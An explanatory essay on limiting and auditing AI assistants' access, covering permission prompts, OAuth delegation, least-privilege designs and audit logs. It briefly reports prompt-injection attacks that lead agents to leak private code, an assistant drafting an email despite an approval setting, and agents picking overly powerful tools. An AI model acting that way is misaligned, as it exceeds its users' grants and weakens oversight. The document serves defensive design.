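Full Disk Access remains, but its new approval screen warns that the Mac "will not be able to protect your data" from the app, Engadget reports. The user must then review a list of what the app could do, which includes reading, changing, deleting and exporting all data, and viewing hidden and recently deleted photos. This is much clearer than a switch beside an app's name. The screen also encourages people to grant access to particular folders. But it still appears only at setup, and a person eager to try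 a new assistant may click through it, as Android users once did with their permission lists.

As of November 2026, macOS 27.3 was still in testing. IBTimes Australia expected a public release in December and cautioned that details could change, while Engadget found no announced date.

#### Annoyance and Apple's own interests

Some testers on Reddit complain that they cannot dismiss the menu-bar reminder. One calls it "super annoying", particularly for window management apps that already have permission. These apps may need to control other apps throughout the day.

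If a window manager keeps the indicator on all day, it annoys people, and they can't tell from it when an assistant starts to read their mail. Letting people hide the indicator for individual apps seems a better compromise than letting them hide it altogether. Hiding it for one trusted app would make it more useful for the others, while an option to hide it completely would help any agent that persuades its users to turn it off during setup.

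Apple also has a commercial interest in these warnings. It makes Siri, which competes with the assistants that need the new permissions, and it decides what access its own software gets as part of macOS. Screenshots of the approval screens use ChatGPT and Claude as examples. If a warning frightens people away from those assistants, some could switch to Siri, whether or not it treats their data more carefully.

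There are reasons to doubt that this is the main motive. The new screens apply to any app that requests the permissions, and the warning about Full Disk Access is accurate. Engadget also points out that Apple markets the Mac Studio specifically for running AI models and agents, so scaring people away from agents would cost it sales. But if Siri doesn't have to ask separately for access to Mail and Messages, and its activity doesn't appear in the menu bar, rival companies will have a good case that Apple is holding them to a stricter standard.

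Developers of backup and assistive apps can apply to Apple for an entitlement, a special right attached to an app, that lets new installations keep the old behaviour. Apple says that apps it already knows keep the old behaviour for now without their developers having to apply. The exemption is sensible for a backup program, which cannot do its job if the user selects only three folders. But Apple decides whether a product counts as a backup tool or as an assistant with a backup function.

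#### Permissions that people have already granted

The new rules apply only to new requests, so apps that already have Full Disk Access keep it. People who granted it to an assistant in September may never see the warning that Apple wrote with such assistants in mind. IBTimes Australia notes that they will have to review the settings themselves. People who have forgotten that they granted access are the least likely to do so.

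Apple had a reason to leave existing permissions alone. If it had withdrawn them all, backups could have stopped suddenly, and some people would have noticed only after losing their files. It could avoid this by leaving the permissions in place and showing each user the new warning once for every app that already has permission. A person with four such apps would see four screens after the update, a small inconvenience for learning about permissions from years ago.

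### Changing or withdrawing a permission

A reminder helps little if people cannot act on it. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 systems from 2024 to 2026 that let users set permissions for agents. Eight came from peer-reviewed publications, 12 came from preprints, and one was open-source software without a paper. Only six clearly let people change or revoke a permission after setting it. Two of those allowed changes only between sessions, so a user could not withdraw an assistant's access during a long task.

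Two other systems turned a user's choices into lasting rules but gave the user no way to prevent or undo this. If Nora let such an assistant send her address to one hotel, she might unknowingly have given it permission to send her address to any hotel in the future.

Most of these systems are research prototypes, and their designers may have left out a way to revoke permissions because they were testing something else. The omission is still surprising given how much effort went into other aims. Twelve of the systems tried to reduce the work of setting permissions, for example by letting people write them in ordinary language. Eleven expressed permissions in a precise, formal way, and twelve enforced them by fixed rules or the user's decision instead of a model's judgement, but no system achieved all three aims.

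The commercial agents did better on revocation, except for Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. Michael and Roesner found no way within the app to take back access to a folder. New sessions started without the old permissions, but earlier sessions stayed in the app's history, and their permissions still applied when they were reopened. As far as the researchers could tell, the only ways to revoke access permanently were to use the operating system's controls, where available, or to remove the app.

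They also cite Zhang and Wang's analysis of 18 web agents, presented in April 2026, which found missing or deceptive options for revoking access. It also found that the permission that took effect could be broader than the one users selected on screen. A person who checks such an agent's settings may therefore feel safer than they are.

Revoking a permission, even when it works, only stops future access. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Sataua that an agent with access to a credit card account can take in its entire transaction history within seconds, and that there is "no taking back" what it has already seen. OpenAI lets users turn off memory sharing between dots and ChatGPT, but this does not automatically delete what the agent has already received. Users have to request deletion separately, so they first need to know what it received.

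## How to separate an assistant's authority from its user's

Nora can withdraw an assistant's access without losing her own only if the services it uses can tell the two of them apart, and often they cannot. Suppose a client's contract is moved to the wrong SharePoint folder. If the assistant signs in as Nora, the record shows her name whether she moved the file herself or the assistant moved it at her request, on a schedule, or because of an instruction hidden in an email. If the assistant signs in with a shared service account, the record shows only the account.

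*AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for AI agents, traces this attribution problem to the assumptions behind OAuth, the standard connectors use to obtain access tokens. OAuth assumes that a person is present to consent and that authority passes only once, from one app to one service. According to the review, developers who apply it unchanged to agents either reuse the user's token or issue a broad, permanent key.

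### Giving the assistant its own identity

The remedy is to give the assistant its own identity and proof of whom it is acting for. The record could then read "office assistant, for Nora", and an administrator could block the assistant without locking Nora out.

OAuth already allows some of this, so the review is a little too bleak. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) note that a common kind of access token has one field for the user and another for the software that obtained the token. They want every agent to have exactly one identifier in the software field, and services to consider both the user and the agent before allowing a request. They work at companies including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta, so the plan has supporters at some of the firms that would have to carry it out.

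An identifier is of little use if any program can claim it, so Kasselman and colleagues tie it to a cryptographic key. The agent's software uses this key to prove its identity without exposing the key to the language model.

The plan also changes what counts as approval. If Nora clicked "Yes" to confirm an action in the assistant's own window, that click alone would not authorize it. The assistant would have to go to the authorization server, the service that issues tokens, which could send a confirmation request to Nora's phone. When Claude created an email draft although the user had set the tool to "Needs approval", that setting existed only in Anthropic's software. Under this plan, the mail service could have refused the request because it came without confirmation from the authorization server.

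### How token exchange works

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how to obtain a token that names both a program and the person it represents. It distinguishes impersonation from delegation. In impersonation, a service that receives the token cannot tell the program from the person. In delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and the token shows the service that the program represents the person.

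Suppose Nora asks her office assistant about today's meetings. The assistant's software sends the authorization server one token that represents Nora and another that represents the assistant. It also names the service it wants to use and the scope it needs. The server checks both tokens. If Nora's token has a field that names who may act for her, the server can check that it names this assistant. It then issues a new token, which might contain the following:

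```
{
  "aud": "calendar-service",
  "scope": "calendar.read",
  "exp": 1796114700,
  "sub": "nora",
  "act": { "sub": "office-assistant" }
}
```

The "sub" (subject) field identifies the person whose rights the token carries, and the "act" (actor) field identifies the program making the request. The "aud" field restricts the token to the calendar service. The "exp" field gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 8:45 a.m. UTC on 1 December 2026. The server normally signs the token, so the assistant cannot replace Nora's name with Daniel's or give itself more time.

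Without the "act" line, this token would not distinguish the assistant from Nora. The standard permits tokens with or without that line and leaves the choice to the server. If the software submits only Nora's token, delegation is impossible. So a company can follow the standard and still be unable to tell who moved the contract.

Token exchange also makes it harder to withdraw permission. The new token has no lasting tie to the ones the assistant exchanged for it, so it may keep working until it expires even if Nora revokes her original grant. This hardly matters if the token lasts one minute, as one does in the standard's examples. But Jones and colleagues also allow refresh tokens for work that continues while the user is away, such as a search at 3 a.m.

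#### When one assistant calls another

Suppose the office assistant asks a travel assistant whether Nora can catch the five o'clock train. The travel assistant needs to read her calendar, so its software exchanges the token it received for a new one. The new token names everyone involved:

```
"sub": "nora",
"act": {
  "sub": "travel-assistant",
  "act": { "sub": "office-assistant" }
}
```

The outer "act" names the program making the request, and the inner one names the program that called it. A third assistant would add another layer.

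However, the standard forbids services to use the inner names to decide on access. If Nora's company distrusts the office assistant, it cannot have the calendar refuse requests that came through that assistant. It would have to stop them earlier, at the authorization server. The inner names are only informational, and they may be incomplete. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, note that the standard has no common rules for preserving or validating the chain. If a server left out the office assistant, the token would look as if Nora had called the travel assistant directly. *AI Identity* likewise finds no production-ready standard that lets every service along a chain verify which person the chain started with.

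### The state of the standards

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, proposes building on protocols that companies already use. One is OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that gives an app a signed statement about the person who has logged in. The paper suggests extending such statements to agents. It also describes a central server where a user could set rules once for all her agents. Nora could block her old mailbox there instead of searching through each assistant's settings, but she would first have to remember that the mailbox exists.

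The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the OAuth standards, has received several drafts on the subject. A draft is valid for at most six months, and many never become standards. The plan by Kasselman and colleagues has made the most progress, because a working group adopted it and, by September 2026, had replaced it with its own draft. The plan mainly explains how to combine other specifications, some of which are still drafts.

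The rest are proposals from individuals. Prasad and colleagues define six ways to record a chain of assistants, and some of these disclose only part of the chain. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) would make the actor field work the same way in several kinds of token. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) combines delegation chains with evidence that the user consented. Senarath (2025) proposed in *OAuth 2.0 Extension* that the authorization request name the agent, so that Nora would consent to a particular assistant. Thilina and Dissanayaka (2025) revised that draft under the same title, but it lapsed in February 2026. This is a pity, since many people would probably understand an assistant's name more easily than a list of scopes.

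### The intersection rule

A token can name the assistant correctly and still open everything that Nora can open. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, describe a grant for a task as a part of the user's authority, which the organization's policy can limit further. If *P* now stands for a set of permissions, such as "read Nora's calendar", and *T* for the permissions that the task covers, the rule is

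*effective authority = P(user) ∩ P(agent) ∩ T*.

The assistant may take an action only if that action appears in all three sets. In this invented example, Nora asks the office assistant to arrange a meeting with Daniel.

| Permission | Nora | Office assistant | Task | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See when Nora is free | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| See when Daniel is free | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
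| Add an event to Nora's calendar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read the notes in Daniel's calendar | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Send email as Nora | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Read Nora's old mailbox | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The assistant's account can read Daniel's notes because it also works for him, and whoever defined the task allowed it to read calendars in general. Without the check on Nora's own permissions, the assistant would be a confused deputy and might show her the notes. Nora can send email, but the assistant cannot because the company has not allowed it to. Only the task's scope protects the old mailbox, because the search that found the clinic's letter would have passed a check of both Nora's permissions and the assistant's.

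#### How authority shrinks along a chain

The office assistant now has three permissions, which make up the set *E₁*. Suppose it asks a scheduling agent to compare the free times. The scheduling agent's authority is

*E₂ = E₁ ∩ P(scheduling agent) ∩ T₂*,

where *T₂* covers only this part of the task. Even if the scheduling agent's account can add events to every calendar in the company, *T₂* includes only seeing when Nora and Daniel are free, so two permissions remain. If the scheduling agent then asks a travel agent when Nora could reach the office, that agent needs only her free times and gets one permission. Each handover starts from the previous result, so it can reduce the authority or leave it unchanged, but never add to it.

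*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of OpenID Connect, would make this compulsory, since no agent could pass on more permissions than it holds. Kumar's *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (2026) would have agents obtain narrower tokens through token exchange. Other designs use tokens that the holder can restrict further but not widen. Zhou and Zhang point out that cryptography can prevent a token from gaining permissions, but the choice of the original scope may still depend on a language model. If the model includes the old mailbox in *T*, the rule will allow the search.

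Authority can also be narrowed to a single action, and Kasselman and colleagues recommend doing this inside a service with transaction tokens. If Nora approves a payment of £40, someone who steals the transaction token from one of the service's internal programs can't use it to pay £400.

Even a narrow permission can become outdated while an action waits in a queue. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading order that an agent queues shortly before the agent's trading limit falls. The proposed system checks the order again before sending it and rejects it if the agent's authority has changed. Shajari tested the system only in simulated trading.

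#### Risks that remain

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that narrow permissions can still combine in harmful ways. Suppose one agent may read salary files and write to a shared folder, while another may read that folder and email people outside the company. Neither exceeds its permissions, but together they can send the salaries to someone outside the company. Parisel proposes mapping which agents can influence each other and reviewing what they could do together. The map shows which routes are possible but doesn't measure how often agents use them.

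The rule also does not ensure that an agent has understood its task. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind warn in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) that small misunderstandings can spread as a chain gets longer, because each agent passes on the request without questioning it. If Nora asks her assistant to keep Friday free and the scheduling agent receives the message "Friday is free", it may book a meeting that day even though all the permissions are in order. The researchers want agents to query ambiguous requests, which would help Nora but also mean more interruptions.

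### Elastic least privilege

To use the intersection rule, somebody has to define *T*, but what a task needs may become clear only once the work has begun. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) illustrates this difficulty with a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where developers store projects in repositories. One type of token lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. To summarize the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools. A token limited to that repository would have prevented a reported attack in which text in a public repository led an agent to publish private code. But the user might next ask the assistant to repair a failed build, which requires changing the code.

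Under this proposal, an agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow more for a limited time, within a limit set by its owner. Borrowing uses points from a budget that refills gradually. The language model can see how many points each permission requires when it plans its work, so it can choose a route that uses fewer points or return a permission early. Some combinations of permissions are forbidden no matter how many points the agent has. For example, an agent may not handle untrusted text, read private data and publish to the outside world all in the same session.

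The cost per minute is

*cost = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)*,

with one term for each borrowed permission. The weight *w* is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administrative changes, in the example weights. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises if the agent has made many recent requests. The multiplier *s* equals 1/(1 − *φ*), where *φ* is the share of a forbidden combination that is already present in the session. For a combination of three, *s* is 1.5 with one element present and 3 with two. The third would make it infinite, so the system refuses the request.

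In the build example, the agent has already handled untrusted text, so reading the code uses 1.5 points per minute. Writing to the public repository adds a second element, and the two permissions together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 points per minute, or about 14 once *h* has risen slightly. The agent reads for six minutes, writes for six and returns both permissions, using 93 points in total. Borrowing both for 20 minutes at the outset would have used 240.

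Parkinson and colleagues also simulate an attack in which a hidden instruction tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The system refuses to let the agent publish anything, but the agent can still borrow access to eight private repositories for between 11 and 18 minutes each before its points run out. Meanwhile, the agent's owner receives a single request for access to 22 more private repositories, supposedly to summarize some issues, and would have good reason to refuse.

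Parkinson and colleagues report no experimental results. They chose the numbers to illustrate the design, and they leave open whether a language model would respond to the prices at all. The limits work whether or not the model cooperates, but only if every route to the data passes through the component that issues permissions. An assistant that inherits Full Disk Access from Terminal can reach the data without going through that component.

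The pricing also offers little protection against brief, unwanted reading. Searching Nora's old mailbox might need one read permission for a minute, which would use only a few points. To prevent the search, somebody would have to place the mailbox outside the agent's outer limit, but Nora has forgotten about the mailbox.

### Adding a layer to existing rules

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) proposes a different design, in which a request should pass both the company's existing access rules and a check of the agent's identity and the authority a user has delegated to it. The delegation can carry conditions, such as allowing an agent to read Nora's mail only from within the company network. It can also be limited in scope, for example to proposals but not budgets, and that scope must narrow along a chain of delegations. The system checks all of this at the time of the request,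 so if Nora leaves a project group, her assistant loses access to the project's files without anyone editing its permissions.

Ibrahim and Li, who work at Huawei, support the design with formal proofs of its correctness and measurements of how much it slows access checks on large artificial rule sets. This evidence does not show whether people would write sensible scopes.

The two designs could work together, since Parkinson and colleagues also leave the existing controls in place. Ibrahim and Li's layer tracks why an agent may act, but it does not penalize an agent with a valid delegation for holding access it does not use. The elastic design discourages unused access, but somebody must set and maintain its weights, budgets and limits. Ibrahim and Li's layer seems the easier place to start for a company whose access rules are in good order.

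### Inherited permissions or narrow grants

Ibrahim and Li argue for reusing a company's existing rules because nobody can list every operation an agent might need. The company has already decided which documents each employee may open. If it wrote separate rules for agents, it would have to update both sets whenever someone changed jobs. An assistant with Nora's access can also follow an unexpected lead, such as a client's reply in an unrelated project folder, without stopping to ask.

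The objection is that employees' permissions are a poor guide to what a task requires. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's analysis, which found that cloud accounts used only 1 percent of their permissions. This suggests that companies could remove much of this access without affecting daily work. But it is easier to see which permissions went unused than to predict which ones somebody will need next month, and some exist for emergencies.

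Another study they cite found that 99.8 percent of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more permissions than necessary. A workflow is an automated script that runs largely the same steps each time, so its needs are much easier to predict than an agent's. Unpredictable tasks therefore cannot fully explain excessive access. Restricting permissions takes effort, so narrow grants are likely to be common only if the software makes them the default.

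It would also be unwise to rely on agents to restrain themselves. In a test with 544 scenarios, also cited by Parkinson and colleagues, 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30 percent of the time. The test focused on this weakness, so the rate may be lower in everyday use, but an agent with all of Nora's permissions would have many chances to make the same choice.

Narrow grants have a serious weakness too. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent often receives its authority before its plan is complete. If the grant is too narrow, the agent must ask for more, which can lead to approval fatigue. Wu, Yang and colleagues propose automating the answers to these requests, but their model predicts what a person is willing to share, so it could grant more than the task needs.

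None of this evidence directly compares inherited permissions with narrow grants. A useful experiment would give agents the same tasks under each approach, then count the failed tasks, the approval requests and the private items read unnecessarily. Parkinson and colleagues suggest a related experiment comparing agents that see no prices, agents with a written instruction to prefer weaker permissions, and agents that see prices with or without an enforced budget.

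Until somebody runs such tests, it makes sense to use the employee's permissions as an outer limit and to narrow them by type of task. An administrator can safely predict that Nora's assistant will not need the finance site to arrange a meeting, even without knowing every file it will need. If a limit is too tight, a failed task will soon reveal it. At home Nora has no administrator, so the assistant's maker would have to set these limits, even though broad access makes its product more useful.

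## What an audit log has to record

Limiting an assistant's authority makes unwanted reading less likely but cannot prevent all of it. The assistant that found Nora's clinic letter had permission to read her old mailbox, so the mail service allowed it. When the assistant mentions the clinic months later, she has to rely on whatever the software logged that night to find out why.

### Eight questions about one night

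Nora will want to know what started the search, which program carried it out, for whom, and under which permission. She will also want to know what the assistant read or changed, what it tried and failed to do, whether anybody approved, and what she could have seen at the time. The invented log below covers all of this. In this example, the assistant was looking for background on a meeting in Hill Street, where the clinic also happens to be.

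```
run          5512, Wednesday 2 December 2026
started by   vendor's timer
actor        home assistant
for          Nora
grant        old mailbox, read only, allowed 14 November 2024

03:00:04  search  old mailbox for "Hill Street"      done     6 previews
03:00:07  read    message 88213                      done     full text
03:00:11  save    note 41 in the assistant's memory  done
03:00:12  move    message 88213 to another folder    refused  read only

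approval     nobody asked; standing permission
shown        nothing
```

Each field earns its place, because without it Nora loses the answer to one of her questions.

| Missing field | What Nora can no longer find out |
|---|---|
| Started by | Whether her own routine, a stranger's message or the vendor's timer set off the search, and so what to switch off |
| Actor | Whether the assistant searched the mailbox or somebody used her password |
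| For | Whose settings the assistant was following, if her husband uses it too |
| Grant | Which permission to withdraw, and when she gave it |
| Items read or changed | Whether the assistant opened the clinic letter or a newsletter, and that it kept a note |
| Refusals | That the assistant tried to move the letter |
| Approval | Whether she pressed "Yes" that night or the software relied on an old answer |
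| Shown | Whether she missed a notification or never got one |

An audit log has to record refused requests, which a vendor could easily leave out because no data was read. NewCore's gateway held all 31 of Grok Bot's requests, so a log of only completed reads would have been empty. Repeated refusals may also be the first sign that an assistant is following a stranger's instructions.

The approval field has to name who or what approved the request. If it said only "approved", a reader couldn't tell whether Nora pressed a button at 3 a.m., chose "Allow Always" two years ago, or knew nothing about the request because a second language model approved it.

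A log also needs a careful definition of "read." The search gave the model previews of six messages, and the model opened only one, message 88213. If the log listed only that message, Nora would not learn that the first lines of the other five had also reached the vendor's servers.

The last field can never be complete, because software can record that it displayed a notice, and ideally the exact wording, but not whether Nora read it.

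### Who should keep the log

Four parties could record that night, and each would see a different part of it.

| Where the log is | What it can show | What it misses | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's vendor | The trigger, the tool calls, the approvals and the notices | Other programs' use of the same mailbox | The vendor |
| The mail service | Every request that reached the mailbox | The reason for it, and perhaps that an assistant sent it | The mail service |
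| Nora's Mac | Programs that open protected files on the Mac | Anything that happens between servers | Anyone with full control of the Mac |
| A gateway | Every request that passes through, including those it refuses | The trigger, and requests that take another route | Whoever runs the gateway |

Only the vendor could fill in all eight fields, because its software runs the timer, calls the tools and controls what appears on Nora's phone. But the vendor also has the most to lose from an embarrassing entry. Gear Live (2026) objects to this conflict of interest in Muse. Meta owns Sentinel, the program that approves Muse's requests, runs it on its own server and writes the audit trail.

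The mail service is a useful check on the vendor if it can recognize an assistant. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, warns that its log does not distinguish other companies' agents from ordinary use of keys and tokens. Notion lets administrators filter its log by person or agent. Microsoft added a similar filter to its sign-in records in 2025, according to Petri's *Microsoft Entra Gets New Logging Tools for Agent and Service Monitoring*. If tokens carried an actor field, any service could offer such a filter.

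A log on the Mac could have helped in Jason Aten's dispute with Meta, which concerned a database on his own computer. Such a log would not record Nora's search, because the vendor's server contacted the mail service directly.

Gateways are best at recording refusals, because a service never receives a request that the gateway blocks and so cannot log it. Apollo GraphQL's *Audit Agent Activity* describes a gateway that lists the program, tool and service for each request, and whether a rule hid part of the response. Administrators can see the structure of a response but not its values, so they might see that an email had a sender and a body but not be able to read either. The view goes back at most 30 days, so it would not help someone who first asks about a request months later.

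In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan, Ezell and colleagues suggest that both vendors and connected services keep logs. They expect the vendor's log to better explain an agent's overall behaviour, and the service's log to show more about the effects. Services also have their own reasons to keep logs, such as spotting abuse. For Nora, the main advantage of two logs is that neither company can quietly rewrite both.

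### How a hash chain exposes changes

Whoever stores an ordinary log can usually edit it. *Forward Secure Sealing for Audit Logs*, from Ghaf, an open-source project for secure computers, warns that an attacker with full control of a machine can change or delete entries without detection. A hash chain makes such changes detectable.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, and the same data always gives the same value. In a chain, the software calculates each hash from the new entry and the hash before it:

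*hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)*.

A toy version reduces each of the four actions in Nora's log to a count, such as 6 for the six previews. Each new hash is the remainder after multiplying the previous hash by 3, adding the count and dividing by 97. The chain starts from 10, so the first hash is 3 × 10 + 6 = 36. Suppose somebody then changes the second entry to record that the assistant opened no messages.

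| Entry | Original count | Original hash | Altered count | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 6 | 36 | 6 | 36 |
| Read | 1 | 12 | 0 | 11 |
| Save note | 1 | 37 | 1 | 34 |
| Refused move | 1 | 15 | 1 | 6 |

If the forger leaves the old hashes in place, anyone who repeats the sums gets 11 where the log has 12. If the forger recalculates everything, the new chain is consistent but ends in 6 instead of 15. Nora can detect this only if her phone, or another device or person the forger does not control, saved the 15 that night.

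The toy function is easy to defeat, because changing the count in the second entry to 98 would also make it hash to 12 and leave the rest of the chain intact. Real hash functions such as SHA-256 produce enormous numbers, and nobody knows a practical way to find a replacement entry with the same hash.

The hash chain must continue across restarts, because otherwise somebody could remove everything from one session without breaking the next. scopecreep-zip, a small software project, loads the last hash from disk and continues from there. Ghaf's *System Logs* describes a separate program that checks each block of entries and signs its place in the chain. Ghaf also requires that someone who steals the current signing key cannot use it to forge earlier entries.

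None of these measures can reveal an event that the software never recorded. If it had left out the clinic letter from the beginning, Nora's chain would have three entries with the hashes 36, 12 and 37, and every sum would be correct. Only another record, such as the mail service's own list of opened messages, would reveal the omission.

This is a good reason to involve a second company. sysdesign-wiki, a collection of notes on software design, lists completeness and a separate keeper among the properties of a trustworthy public log. Its example is a log at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, connected with Meta's encrypted backups. Meta could do something similar for Muse by giving an outside company only the latest hash of each user's log. That company could then expose later changes without seeing the entries, though it could not tell whether the log was complete to begin with.

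### What current products record

#### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Companies that use Microsoft 365 can search Copilot's activity in Purview, Microsoft's set of compliance tools. If a company has auditing on, the records appear without further setup. Microsoft lists fields for the user, the time, the app, the agent and its version. Each record refers to the files, emails and other items that Copilot used, and can include whether Copilot read, created or changed them and whether the action succeeded. If a policy blocked access, the record can include which one. It can also include a suspected prompt injection in a particular file.

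Nora could use these records to answer most of her questions about what Copilot read and what the system refused. They are less useful for explaining why she could open a file. Microsoft's list of common fields doesn't include the permission that allowed the access, so an investigator would have to work out separately that somebody once shared a finance folder with her department.

The log also keeps only identifiers for prompts and responses, though authorized staff can look up the text in other Purview tools. According to Microsoft, the records contain no information identifying the device and don't show when Copilot refers to a meeting transcript in Teams. If a meeting has no transcript, auditing of Copilot in Teams doesn't work at all. One page of Microsoft's documentation describes logs of administrators' changes to Copilot, while another lists them as unsupported, so at least one page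 is probably out of date.

Microsoft keeps records of other companies' AI applications for 180 days and charges for each record, but its description of the log gives no retention period for Copilot's own records. If the same limit applied to those, an entry from 2 December would expire on 31 May, and Nora could not look it up if the assistant first mentioned the clinic in June.

The user probably could not open the log. CIAOPS's *Copilot audit logs in Purview* (2026) explains that searching it requires a special audit role, and describes it to administrators as "a feature you’ve been ignoring". Copilot also has a simpler activity view, apparently for users, that lists what someone asked an agent to do, the tools it used and the content it created. This view helps with checking a task, but may be less useful for finding work that nobody requested, or cases where the agent read something without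 creating any content.

#### The gap in Copilot's log

In 2025 Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio found that Copilot omitted some file accesses from its audit log. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he noticed the omission on 4 July, and Microsoft scheduled the full fix for 17 August. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a test after the fix in which the record listed the files correctly.

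Microsoft told Korman on 14 August that it had no plans to disclose the fault. Neowin's *Microsoft Copilot's quiet flaw exposes audit log failures* also reports that the company said it would not tell customers, which is why Korman published the fault himself. Microsoft explained to him that it issues a public vulnerability number only when customers must take action, and that it had updated Copilot automatically.

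That reasoning works for the software but not for the old records. A company that had already used the log to decide whether an employee opened a confidential file might need to reconsider that decision, and it could not know this unless somebody told it.

The fault also shows why a single log is risky. When Copilot opens a file for Nora, the log shows a Copilot interaction rather than an ordinary file access by her. Korman considers this correct, because it keeps her actions apart from the assistant's. But if the Copilot record leaves out the file, there may be no second entry to check it against.

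#### GitLab's agents

GitLab's *Audit AI events* describes a log for the agents that work on code in GitLab. The log groups events into sessions and shows each session's kind of agent, project, start time and the person who triggered it. By default, an event lists a service account as its author and the human user in separate fields. This is close to the "office assistant, for Nora" entry that a good log needs. If the session uses the person's own token, the event lists the person as its author and omits the separate fields.

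Some of GitLab's automated processes record only details such as the time, the model and the names of the tools. An investigator could see which tools an agent used but not what they returned.

The larger problem is that storage is off by default. Unless someone turns it on before an incident, GitLab writes no session data to its database, although it can stream events live to another system. A company that runs its own gateway for the agents must also configure the gateway to forward events, or the log stays empty. Only owners of a top-level group can open the log, so most of the developers named in it cannot. GitLab does not state a retention period, and the feature was still in beta.

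#### Claude in Slack

Anthropic's business version of Claude can work in Slack channels, usually under its own identity. According to Anthropic, the transcripts contain the prompts, Claude's responses, and each tool call with its result. When Claude changes code, the change lists Claude's app as the author and links to the Slack conversation that led to it. The link shows what started the work, which the logs of connected services often don't show.

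Ordinary users can see part of this trail because everyone in a channel can read Claude's threads there. Anthropic explains that they can also ask Claude which jobs it has scheduled and have it disable one. A list on a settings page would be safer than an answer from a model, but users can get this information without an administrator.

When Claude uses somebody's personal connector, the log records the request under that person's name, so an investigator may need the transcript to see that Claude made it.

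The transcripts are far more detailed than Copilot's audit records. They show an investigator exactly what the model received, so they also contain far more private text.

#### Muse

Muse's record is the one most clearly meant for ordinary people. At the launch, Meta (2026) promised a "complete audit trail" of everything Muse has done and plans to do. Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) adds that the record includes every permission the user has approved. Including planned actions is valuable because a user who sees one in time can still stop it.

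These descriptions leave unclear what counts as something Muse "has done". Meta says that connecting an email account lets Muse review messages proactively. A useful record would list each message Muse opened, even if it found nothing worth mentioning, and show what Sentinel refused. Meta gives no retention period. Users can reset Muse to delete all their Muse data. If that includes the record, a user who resets Muse after it does something unexpected and unwelcome also deletes the evidence of what it did.

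The same announcement tells UK users to ask Muse what it can access. This advice is surprising after Muse's wrong answer to Aten. Meta should send people to the settings and the audit trail first.

Meta also plans a version that encrypts the whole virtual machine with a key only the user holds. Meta then couldn't read a log stored there, but it would still write the software that determines what the log records.

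### Proposals to make agents visible

Chan and colleagues use "visibility" to mean information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. They propose identifiers and real-time monitoring alongside logs.

An identifier tells a website or service that it is dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. In a request between programs, it could be a short line of text at the start. It could also point to an "agent card" that names the developer and user and lists the agent's tools and permissions. If an agent defrauded people, a regulator could use the card to find the company that runs it and ask for an investigation.

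Real-time monitoring software checks whether an agent is, for example, exceeding a usage limit or about to leak private data. It can do this without storing the data it checks. Such monitoring works for clear rules but not for harm that emerges slowly. Some logs may therefore have to outlast the agent they describe, and investigators may have to combine the logs of two agents if one continues the other's work.

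Chan and colleagues want the level of detail to match the risk, so an agent that trades on financial markets would need a fuller log than one that sorts recipes. They present these measures as options for further study and do not call for immediate adoption. They also acknowledge that people can bypass all three measures by running agents themselves. Cloud providers might notice a company running thousands of agents, but nobody would notice a single agent on a home laptop.

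*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) urges governments to support standards for identifiers and work with developers early on. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can design agents to record their own activities in detail, which is hard to demand of human agents, but finds that visibility remains limited.

Products have followed unevenly. Microsoft, Notion and GitLab can now mark at least some agents in their records. Muse seems to do the opposite on the open web. Fingerprint's *How to Detect Meta’s Muse AI Agent Traffic* claims that Muse gives websites no verifiable identity and hides the usual signs of automated browsing. Fingerprint sells software to detect such agents, so it benefits when websites worry about them, but it also names a technical standard that other agents use to identify themselves. If the claim is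 right, a shop's records would show Muse as an ordinary customer, and only Meta's log would record that the agent placed the order.

Users may have reasons to prefer agents that don't identify themselves. Axios reports that Resy, a restaurant booking service, threatens to delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. Nora could lose her account if her agent identified itself honestly, even if she only wanted a table for two. Identifiers are therefore unlikely to spread unless websites can use them to set reasonable limits on agents instead of banning them all.

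### Sensitive text, surveillance and unread logs

A log of what an assistant did with Nora's mail may contain some of that mail. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* argues that putting the text of prompts into a general audit log would be a major privacy violation, because administrators could read it. An attacker who took over an administrator's account could read it too, and would find the company's secrets collected in one place.

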